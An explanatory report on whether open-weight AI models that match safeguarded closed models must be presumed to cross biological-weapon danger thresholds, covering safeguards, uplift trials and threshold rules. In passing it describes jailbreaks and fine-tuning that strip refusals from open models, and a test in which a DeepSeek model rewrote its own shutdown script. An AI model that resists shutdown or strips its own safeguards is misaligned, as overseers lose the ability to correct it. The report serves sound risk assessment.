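# Whether open-weight models that match safeguarded closed models cross the same danger thresholds

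## The question and the terms it needs

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and people can use it only through the services of the developer or its chosen partners. In 2025 two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, added extra protections to new closed models because the models might help someone make a biological weapon. Since then other developers, most of them Chinese, have published open-weight models that score about as well as those closed models or their successors on widely used tests. The dispute is over whether such an open-weight model must be presumed equally dangerous, mainly in biology and to a lesser degree in hacking.

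### What open weights are

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* likens them to billions or trillions of dials, which an algorithm adjusts during training until the system can predict and then generate text. Much of what the model has learned lies in the dials' final settings, which are called weights. Anyone who has the weights and a fairly short program to run them has the model.

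For example, the Beijing company Moonshot AI offers its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The public page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, provides the files of the 2.8-trillion-parameter model and a few lines of code that download and start it. Running the model is harder than downloading it. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill about 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory, so most users would have to rent machines from a cloud provider.

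The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges forms of access to models on a scale from closed to open. At the closed end are models that no outsider can use. Next come chat applications, then programming interfaces through which customers send requests by code, then interfaces that also let customers fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes). After these come models with downloadable weights, and at the open end are models whose weights are published together with the training data and code. The last two groups count as open-weight.

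Companies and newspapers often say "open source" instead. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) notes that, for AI models, this phrase mostly means open weights. Many of these models come with licence conditions. The licence of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), allows commercial use and further training. According to ITHome's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), only organisations with a yearly turnover above 10 billion dollars must pass a security review, and only if they want to offer the model to others as a service. Such terms may influence large firms, but they don't stop someone who is already planning a crime.

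### What a closed service can do that a download cannot

Safeguards are the measures that stop people from misusing a model. Anthropic described a full set of them in May 2025, when it activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a package of security and misuse protections, for its model Claude Opus 4.

One layer of protection is in the model itself, which Anthropic trains to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as it did before ASL-3. Users can sometimes get around this training with a jailbreak, a way of phrasing or structuring a request that defeats the refusal. ASL-3 therefore adds classifiers, separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of harmful material. Anthropic also scans traffic after the fact, pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and exchanges information about threats with partners.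 When someone finds a new jailbreak, the company can generate many variants of it and train a better classifier on them. A provider can also close the account of a customer who repeatedly makes dangerous requests.

These measures would do little good if someone stole the weights, so ASL-3 also includes more than 100 security controls. One of them limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model. The weights are so large that copying them out at that rate would take a long time, and unusual traffic could reveal the theft.

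Publishing the weights undoes most of this, as the following table shows.

| Safeguard | In a closed service | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Works until someone finds a jailbreak | Travels with the weights, but users can train it away |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | Run on the developer's servers | Stay behind; each user decides whether to run any |
| Monitoring and account bans | The developer sees the traffic and can act on it | The developer sees neither the users nor their requests |
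| Later fixes | Reach every user at once | Reach only those who choose to install them |
| Security against theft | Keeps the other safeguards in force | Has nothing left to protect |
| Removal of dangerous training data | Lowers the model's ability | Still lowers it, and is hard to reverse |

Bengio and colleagues stress that a release is irreversible. Hugging Face can take a model off its site, which would deter casual users, but copies survive on other sites and on private disks. Removing dangerous training data is the main safeguard that keeps much of its effect after release. In research they cite, it prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. Moonshot AI took a related approach to cyber offence and cut hacking data before it released the weights, according to *Moonshot releases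 Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

The effect of the outer layers varies by model and behaviour. Concordia AI, an outside evaluator, tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model did so 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. The test did not involve weapons, but it shows why a result from the hosted version of a model is a poor guide to how the downloaded version will behave.

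### What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger protections. The developer writes it down in advance so that pressure around a launch does not influence the decision to strengthen them.

OpenAI labels a model High capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. This definition relies on the idea of uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. A model that only repeats textbook material gives little uplift. Anthropic uses a similar standard for its ASL-3 protections, which target help with long, end-to-end weapons work that goes beyond what people can already do without language models. Anthropic does not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula of sarin.

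Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it crosses a danger threshold. The developer has to draw out the model's full ability with good prompts, tools, enough computing power and sometimes extra training. This is called elicitation, and doing it poorly makes the model look safer than it is. The developer then assesses the results and usually publishes them in a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

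The decision rule matters more for the present question than the tests do. Under Anthropic's policy, the company must apply the higher protections if a model has reached a threshold, and also if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. In symbols (which are not Anthropic's), let *a* be the model's dangerous ability, *T* the threshold and *m* a safety margin. The stronger protections apply unless the developer has shown that

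*a* < *T* − *m*.

A rule-out is a finding that *a* is below *T*. If the tests show that *a* is at or above *T*, the model has crossed the threshold. A wide range of results in between establishes neither, and the protections apply in those cases too.

Neither of the closed models that started the dispute had been shown to cross its developer's danger threshold. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that its model ChatGPT agent met the definition of High. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

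For a closed model, this kind of caution is fairly easy to reverse. Anthropic said that it might remove or adjust the protections if Claude Opus 4 later proved to be below the threshold. A developer that has published a model's weights can't make a similar correction if it later learns that the model was above the threshold.

### The releases, May 2025 to November 2026

- May 2025: Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a closed model, under ASL-3.
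- July 2025: OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a closed model that can use a web browser and run code, and treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry.
- 5 August 2025: OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model in two sizes. Fortune (2025) described it as the company's first open model since GPT-2.
- 27 January 2026: Moonshot AI released the open-weight Kimi K2.5. It was one of ten notable open releases within about three weeks that Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, went through.
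- June 2026: Z.ai released GLM-5.2.
- 27 July 2026: Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) the largest open-weight model up to that date.
- August 2026: Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, the date of SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). It held the weights back for two more weeks of safety evaluation, because of the model's skill in cybersecurity, and published them on 28 August.
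- October and November 2026: A new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash headed the list of open releases that Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, compiled on 20 October. Three days later Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and, in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, promised the weights by 4 November. They were out by 5 November, when TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) appeared.

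### The inference

The argument that links the closed models on this list to the open ones has three steps.

1. A developer treats a closed model as over a capability threshold. This closed model is the reference model.
2. An open-weight model reaches parity with the reference model: on the same tests, its scores are equal within the margin of error.
3. Therefore the open-weight model is over the threshold too.

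The argument that models with matching abilities cross the same danger thresholds is appealing because, if ability is what makes a model dangerous, it would be odd to restrict one model and release another that is equally able. The argument also saves work, since good tests of dangerous ability are slow and expensive, while published scores are free.

At least one open-weight developer, DeepSeek, now reasons in a similar way. Under a risk policy published on 3 December 2026, it compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones. According to ChinaTechNews, a model weaker than the best open one is in tier L1 and can be released under standard procedures. A model that matches or beats the best open one, but not the leading closed ones, is in L2 and needs further analysis, mitigation measures, tests without guardrails and ethics committee approval.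 A model that reaches the level of the leading closed models is in L3, and DeepSeek will publish its weights only if it can document a safety margin below its red lines. Parity with a closed model would settle the result in the three-step argument, but at DeepSeek it only leads to a stricter examination.

The argument can break down in four places.

The label on the reference model may be only a precaution. If Anthropic or OpenAI never established that its model had crossed the threshold, matching that model's ability cannot establish that another model has. In the notation above, a failed rule-out means that nobody has shown *a* < *T* − *m*. Parity with the reference model therefore shows neither *a* < *T* − *m* nor *a* ≥ *T* for the open-weight model. Whether this uncertainty is reason enough to hold back a release is a separate question, and much of the disagreement is about it.

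A model could cross one developer's danger threshold but not another's. OpenAI's definition concerns novices and severe biological harm, while Anthropic's protections cover four classes of weapon and long, multi-step work. DeepSeek classifies models by comparing them with others and relies on expert judgement, with no fixed numerical limits. Moonshot AI and Z.ai have no duty to follow a policy that Anthropic wrote for itself.

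The scores are also hard to compare. A developer can test its own model with the refusals and filters off, and with plenty of tools and computing time. An outsider who tests the same model through the public service may run into refusals, which lower the score without reflecting what the model can do. The subject of the tests matters just as much. Z.ai placed GLM-5.3 alongside leading closed models on an index that, according to ITHome, covers knowledge, reasoning, coding and agent tasks. An equal total on such an index is weak evidence of equal ability in virology. DeepSeek grades its models separately for each area of risk, since a model that trails on average can still lead in one of them.

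Even a fair comparison of two models' scores in the relevant subject doesn't fully measure how dangerous they are. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek's policy considers a model's behavioural tendencies, the resources it can call on and the setting in which people use it, as well as its ability. An open-weight model may be more dangerous than a closed model with the same score, because it lacks the outer safeguards and anyone can train it further, which could raise its score after release. But a high score on written questions may not translate into a novice's success at a laboratory bench, and in that case neither model is as dangerous as its score suggests.

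### Three answers

One answer is to presume that an open-weight model that matches a safeguarded closed model has crossed the same threshold, and to treat it that way until evidence shows otherwise. Another is to judge each model by its own tests, against a threshold suited to its developer and form of release. The third is to count only what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible.

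## What Anthropic and OpenAI decided, and on what evidence

The evidence Anthropic and OpenAI had when they labelled their closed models determines how much any of the three answers can rely on those labels. Both companies published test results for biology. The results are mixed, and no single score determined either company's decision, so each had to use its judgement.

### Claude Opus 4

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the ASL-3 threshold if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" to get, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An undergraduate degree in science or engineering counts as a basic background. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 adds that the company measures success against what people could do with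 the tools of 2023. This baseline stays fixed as other models improve, so a model can cross the threshold even if rival models already give the same help.

Anthropic's previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold not to need the stronger protections, but it had improved on some biology tests, and Anthropic expected a successor to come close to the threshold. After that launch, the company decided to protect its next leading model whether or not it reached the threshold, both to be ready and to start learning how to run the new safeguards. Claude Opus 4's label therefore reflects that earlier decision as well as the model's test results.

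Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out tests, where a low score shows that a model is below the threshold, and rule-in tests, where a high score shows that it has crossed the threshold. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually require people to attempt a task with and without the model. For Claude Opus 4, the company relied mainly on rule-out tests. It ran them on several versions of the model from different points in training, including "helpful-only" versions that had not been trained to refuse requests. It gave every version's scores to the executives who made the decision.

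The test closest to the threshold's wording was a trial with people. Anthropic hired participants through two contracting firms, put them in groups of 8 to 10 and gave them up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, with margins of 11 to 13 points. Dividing the average with the model by the average without it gives the uplift ratio:

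63% / 25% ≈ 2.5

Anthropic's exact figure was 2.53. The ratio was 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had tested in an earlier round.

Anthropic's threat analysis treated a ratio of 2.8 or less as acceptable. A ratio of 5 or more, or a raw gain of at least 80 percentage points, would mean significant additional risk. Claude Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged its result too close to the 2.8 limit to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

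The arithmetic supports that caution. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, a difference well within the margin of error, the ratio would have been about 2.9, above the 2.8 mark. With 8 to 10 people in a group, a few unusually good or bad plans could change the result that much. The trial also could not have reached the upper bound. With a control average of 25%, perfect plans from everyone who used Claude would have produced a ratio of 4 and a raw gain of 0.75, both below the marks for significant additional risk. The trial therefore could not show that a model posed that risk, even though it could fail to rule it out. It also tested only written plans, and every participant's plan contained critical failures.

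Even so, it was more than other developers had. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven companies and lists such a trial only for Anthropic, with "None" entered for OpenAI. Anthropic later ran a separate virology trial for its next threshold up, ASL-4. That trial used a different task, so its ratios shouldn't be compared with these.

Claude Opus 4's most worrying scores came from two long virology tasks, which it worked through by itself with software tools. Anthropic counts a score under 50% as below the threshold and a score over 80% as above it, and investigates further if the score is in between. Allowed five attempts at each task, the model scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Anthropic wrote that the results increased its concern, but did not conclude from them that the model had crossed the threshold.

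| Test | Anthropic's mark | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | Acceptable at 2.8 or less; significant added risk at 5 or more | 2.53 |
| Two long virology tasks | Below the threshold under 50%; above it over 80% | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the mark, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 already was |
| Questions on weapons knowledge | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 of 33 |
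| Evading the screening of DNA orders | Full success for at least one pathogen | No full success |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

Some of these rows are of little use for measuring the change from one model to the next. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released without ASL-3, had already scored above the experts' average on the virology questions. It had also scored 18 of 33 on weapons knowledge, slightly better than Claude Opus 4, though Anthropic considered the human grading on that test unreliable.

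Expert opinion pointed more clearly towards caution. Deloitte staff with long experience in biosecurity spent three days trying out scenarios in conversation with the model. They reported substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon, but also found critical errors that would have prevented many people from succeeding. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before, and Anthropic cited this in both documents when explaining its decision. There was no numerical mark for this evidence.

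Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the long virology tasks, which also put it above the cutoff for clearly ruling out the danger threshold. Anthropic still ruled it out, because the model had improved only modestly on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the Deloitte testers saw no significant rise in risk. An outsider could not have worked out from the virology scores alone that Claude Opus 4 would get ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 would not.

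Anthropic based its "could not rule out" judgement on the evidence as a whole. Some results were reassuring and others were not, and together they did not make the company confident that Claude Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic was also unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world, and used a probabilistic model to estimate this. It was more confident that the model was below the ASL-4 threshold, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes. On unusual biology questions meant for that level, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.45 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41, a gap smaller than the margin of error, and an outside expert found no overall advance.

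The safeguards Anthropic then switched on were narrower than the threshold, which covers four classes of weapon. The new classifiers at first blocked only material on biological weapons. They mainly targeted universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably get past the safeguards on many dangerous questions, because a weapons project would need many exchanges over a long time. Anthropic planned to fix newly discovered jailbreaks within days or weeks, and it could exempt vetted organisations from some of the blocks. When it reran the biology prompts from its refusal tests with the new protections on, the protections blocked every harmful answer. The security controls were meant to protect against thieves without state backing. A revision effective 14 May 2025, recorded in the change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), had removed sophisticated insiders from their scope.

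### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, when it classed ChatGPT agent as High for biological risk. ChatGPT agent is in the same family as o3, an earlier reasoning model, and adds a web browser, a terminal for running code and the ability to research a question over many steps. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first OpenAI product to be classed as High for biological risk, so o3 had not received the label.

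OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the label as a precaution, taken without definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help novices. OpenAI tested versions with and without refusals and asked SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, to examine the product. On most of the tests, ChatGPT agent did about as well as o3.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Comparison |
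|---|---|---|
| Long questions on the stages of a biological threat | Above 20% at every stage | o3 with browsing was also above 20% at every stage |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | No higher than earlier models | All models, even the older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40% |
| 108 open questions on laboratory protocols | Highest of the models | All models were below the median expert, at 42% |
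| Questions on hands-on know-how | Above 63%, below 80% | The same was true of every model tested; a strong PhD expert scored 63% |
| SecureBio's 25 selected virology questions | Easy ones right, hard ones wrong | o3 showed the same pattern |
| SecureBio's ten literature-search questions | 4 right | o3 averaged 1.5 |

ChatGPT agent scored below o3 on two further SecureBio question sets, about human pathogens and molecular biology. SecureBio noticed that the product had apparently changed during those tests and had begun to answer after a single short step, without its usual long searches. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about the model's full ability.

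OpenAI's protocol questions show that a comparison with human experts can depend on which questions are in the test. The company had previously published a score of 43% for o3 with browsing, just above the median expert. It then removed additional contaminated questions, which a model could answer by looking up the solution, and the same model's score dropped below the median expert's. Anyone comparing published scores for an open-weight model and a closed one needs to know which version of the test was used for each.

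### Why ChatGPT agent was High and o3 was not

OpenAI's main explanation was that small gains add up. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and each new one was a little better. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one may find a minor difference every time and never notice that the series has passed the threshold. OpenAI therefore decided to act at this step, although the improvement was small. By the same reasoning, o3 may have been only slightly less dangerous than the new model, and OpenAI treated the two differently because it had stopped waiting for proof that the threshold had been crossed.

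The model's tools also affected what it could do. SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 on tasks that didn't require research across many sources, and better on tasks that did. Two virologists with years of experience with dangerous pathogens probed it for about ten hours and found that its citations were more accurate than those of earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to find, and that it could handle several connected requests at once. SecureBio considered some of this qualitatively new and particularly useful to a malicious user. Most of the question sets in the table above would miss this change, because they measure whether the model knows or can work out a single answer.

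OpenAI also had seven experts use a version of the model without refusals for three to five hours each. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, because these users already have laboratory experience and judgement. An inexperienced user would still need practical skills, and the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. These findings fit awkwardly with the definition of High, which is about novices, because the experts expected more experienced users to benefit most. They did also worry about a resourceful novice who keeps trying.

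An open-weight model that equals ChatGPT agent on ordinary virology questions also equals o3, so those scores alone aren't enough to classify it as High. But ChatGPT agent's browser, terminal and research routine are software around a model, and people can add similar software to a model they have downloaded. Testing an open-weight model without such software would leave out much of what set ChatGPT agent apart from o3.

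### How the labels changed after 2025

OpenAI wrote that it had decided to treat the reasoning version of GPT-5, its next main model, as High in biology, "similarly to ChatGPT agent". OpenAI later applied the label to cheaper and faster products. According to Tokenfeed's *OpenAI's fastest model is now a biosecurity concern*, GPT-5.5 Instant was the first model in OpenAI's low-latency line to get it.

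By September 2026 the scores behind the label had risen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a troubleshooting test of 156 questions about experiments that went wrong. Scientists based the questions on protocols from their own laboratories, and the answers are not online. OpenAI uses the score of a strong PhD expert, 36.4%, as an indicative mark for High. GPT-6 Astra scored 48%, or 63% after an adjustment for questions that it refused. It fell short of the marks on all four current tests for Critical, the next biology level. On one, which involves predicting how well variants of a harmless virus will package, it scored 0.53 against a mark of 0.60. These results are much better evidence of expert knowledge than OpenAI had for ChatGPT agent, but they still come from written and computational tests, and OpenAI suspects that the troubleshooting test is nearly too easy to be useful.

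In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, a level that includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Weeks later, in September, it concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. During one internal test the model had found and used two previously unknown security flaws. Testers can let a model attack real software on an isolated computer, and a working attack is direct evidence of hacking ability. Biology testers can't responsibly let a novice try to make a weapon, so they rely on substitute tests, and doubt is harder to remove.

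On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a comprehensive rewrite of its rules for dangerous abilities, and began to publish Risk Reports covering all its deployed models together. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a shift from yes-or-no findings at each threshold to an assessment of overall risk. It lists the threshold for known weapons as likely crossed.

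This threshold is now called CB-1 and covers chemical and biological weapons that already exist. It still concerns significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. CB-2 covers new weapons, and a model reaches that threshold if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it is hard to say "with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1. Mythos 5 gave specific, usable information that could save even specialists a lot of time, so the company treated it as having CB-1 capabilities.

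In the same card, Anthropic explained that it may examine a possible crossing in less detail if its safeguards already keep the risk low, since the answer then matters less to the overall assessment. This is sensible for a closed model, because a company that will run the classifiers anyway gains little from spending months on whether it has to. A developer about to publish weights can't rely on such safeguards, so its decision depends much more on what the model can do. Anthropic's labels become less informative for that developer as they come to reflect Anthropic's safeguards as well as its models' abilities.

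In July, Anthropic still wrote that it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. In September it wrote more firmly that it judged Claude Mythos 5.1 to have them, though with some uncertainty. OpenAI classifies its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as High in biology and chemistry and Critical in cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

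| Date | Model | The developer's position on the lower biology threshold |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Cannot rule out a crossing; protects the model as a precaution |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Has no definitive evidence; treats the model as High |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Finds it hard to be fully confident; treats the model as over CB-1 |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities, with some uncertainty |
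| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Rates both models High |

A newer version of a model isn't always more capable in biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up. Developers also sometimes add safeguards before a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but found this much less obvious than with earlier models. It therefore put extra biology classifiers on Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, and gave only vetted users access to the full biological abilities. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* cites this case as evidence that developers make many of their real decisions before a model has clearly crossed a threshold, and proposes formal warning levels for that stage.

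Anthropic kept the same arrangement in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. An open-weight developer can't split access this way, because everyone who downloads the weights gets the same model.

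### What the two decisions establish

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI could not show, with the tests they used, that their models were safely below a threshold, but neither company measured a crossing. The planning trial with Claude Opus 4 came closest to measuring how much a model helps people with basic training, and its result was within the range Anthropic considered acceptable. The 83% score on a virology task was above a rule-in mark, but the model worked alone, so the score does not measure how much a beginner would gain. OpenAI had experts' opinions about novices but reported no trial with novices.

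The same evidence doesn't show that the models are harmless. Claude Opus 4 would have fallen outside the acceptable range if the control group had scored three points lower, and specialists told both companies that their models had become more useful for dangerous work.

An outsider would find it hard to show that an open-weight model matches either of them. They would need to run the long virology tasks and a comparable trial with people, and have biosecurity specialists work with the model for several days, all with refusals off and good tools attached. Anthropic also shares some of its biological marks and results only with its testing partners, because publishing them could help an attacker. A match with Claude Mythos 5.1 would be stronger evidence that an open-weight model had crossed a danger threshold than a match with Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be over CB-1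 but had only been unable to rule out a crossing for Opus 4.

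## The case for presuming that an equal open model has crossed

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent, and neither company could rule out that its model had crossed its danger threshold. Supporters of a presumption can argue from these results without proving that either model had crossed. If an open-weight model does as well on the same tests, its developer can't use those tests to rule out a crossing either.

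### What a failed rule-out carries over

The argument rests on consistency. Suppose a company tests a closed model and can't conclude from the results that it is safely below the threshold. If an open-weight model gets the same results, anyone applying the same standard to them can't conclude that it is safely below the threshold either. Higher scores would make that conclusion even harder to support.

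This conclusion is about the evidence, and the model itself may be on either side of the threshold. Suppose, for example, that the threshold is 10 on a scale of dangerous ability, the safety margin is 1, and imprecise tests show only that the closed model is between 7 and 11. The company can't clear the model, because that would require the whole range to be below 9, and it can't establish a crossing either, because that would require the whole range to be at 10 or above. An open-weight model with the same results is also between 7 and 11, but not necessarily at the same point. The closed model could be at 8 and the open-weight model at 10.5, or the other way round.

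Presuming that a model has crossed a danger threshold means treating it as if it has until there is better evidence. Similarly, a doctor who can't rule out a fracture from a blurred X-ray may splint the arm, and should then do the same for the next patient whose X-ray looks the same, without having diagnosed a fracture in either patient.

The argument works only if the open-weight model matches the results that kept the company from ruling out that the closed one had crossed the threshold. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic pointed to tasks about acquiring viruses, multi-step tool use, and sessions with expert testers. An open-weight model that equals Opus 4 only on written virology questions has not matched any of those results.

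It is also becoming harder to show that any model is below a danger threshold. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal danger in an AI system but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang also notes that in the same month Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help state weapons programmes, and warned that clearly ruling out this higher threshold might soon be impossible. Anthropic described a similar difficulty with its threshold for automated AI research.

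Krueger's statement is stronger than the 2025 record supports, since Anthropic did clear Sonnet 4, although this took considerable judgement. But if rule-outs become impossible, the argument will apply to every strong model, closed or open. That would help the case for a presumption, because waiting for proof of safety would mean waiting indefinitely. It would also weaken the case, because we would learn little about any particular model from a label that fits every strong one.

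### The open model inherits the doubt

It can be reasonable to treat a model as over a threshold even if it probably isn't. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Fortune could not say for sure that ChatGPT agent would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but thought releasing it without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible."

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much of this doubt passes to an open-weight model. Suppose the reference model has crossed the threshold with probability 0.3. If it has, an open-weight model with equal scores has crossed with probability 0.8. This is less than 1 because equal scores can hide a difference in the ability that matters. If the reference model has not crossed, the open-weight model has crossed with probability 0.05, since it might be the stronger of the two in biology. The overall probability for the open-weight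 model is then

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.24 + 0.035 = 0.275.

The doubt about whether the reference model has crossed the threshold therefore applies to the open-weight model too. With these numbers, someone who says the open-weight model "has crossed" because the reference model carries that label would be wrong almost three times out of four. Closer parity would not help much, because even if the two models always fell on the same side of the threshold, the probability that the open-weight model has crossed would rise only to 0.3. Better evidence about the reference model makes a much larger difference, as the next table shows with the other two numbers unchanged.

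| Probability that the reference model has crossed | Probability that the open-weight model has crossed |
|---|---|
| 0 (the company later clears it) | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.275 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.725 |

The top row matters because Anthropic said it might still find that Claude Opus 4 is below the threshold. If it did, we would lose most of the reason to suspect that an equal open-weight model has crossed it.

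Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, published a real estimate of about this size in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, written soon after the launch of Claude Opus 4. He gave perhaps a 35% chance that OpenAI's o3 was over the relevant threshold if testers drew out its full ability, and stressed that he was not calling a crossing likely. He also concluded from Anthropic's announcement and published virology scores that other companies pretty likely had, or would soon have, models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons.

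Greenblatt did not demand a ban on open release. He expected the release of such models to cause many deaths, but he thought open weights would help outside researchers reduce a larger danger, the loss of human control over AI. He would not campaign for or against release, though he considered it an aggressive step for a company to publish, on its own authority, a model with a reasonable chance of being over the threshold. His position shows that someone can suspect a model has crossed without deciding what its developer should do.

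### Why open weights call for more caution

A company can correct a mistake in a closed model after releasing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April, then went back to an earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

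The safeguards inside an open-weight model are also weak. Researchers at Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and could defeat the built-in safeguards of every one, according to University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026). Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed have appeared since its release. Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make them laborious to remove. Even harmless further training, such as adapting a model to a company's documents, can accidentally weaken its refusals.

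Many developers also publish little that could settle the doubt. Casper and colleagues took the ten organisations whose 2025 language models had been downloaded most from Hugging Face by October 2025, and read the technical reports for each one's most popular model or model family. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what the model could do after deliberate tampering. None reported training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. Casper and colleagues note that developers may do more than they report.

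A wider review by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, found much the same. It proposed four evaluation practices suited to open weights and checked 37 families of models released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none. Governments may not fill the gap. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the new voluntary US safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models.

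None of this makes an open-weight model more capable than its scores suggest, though further training may. Weak safeguards and irreversible release are reasons to act at a lower probability that the model has crossed a threshold. The missing tests matter because their results could overturn the presumption that it has. If a developer has published nothing about its model's biological abilities, outsiders can only compare it with a reference model.

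In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered it especially important to test OpenAI's gpt-oss in biology because the company had just treated its closed model ChatGPT agent as High. They did not presume that gpt-oss was High too. Transformer notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

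### Adler's forecast

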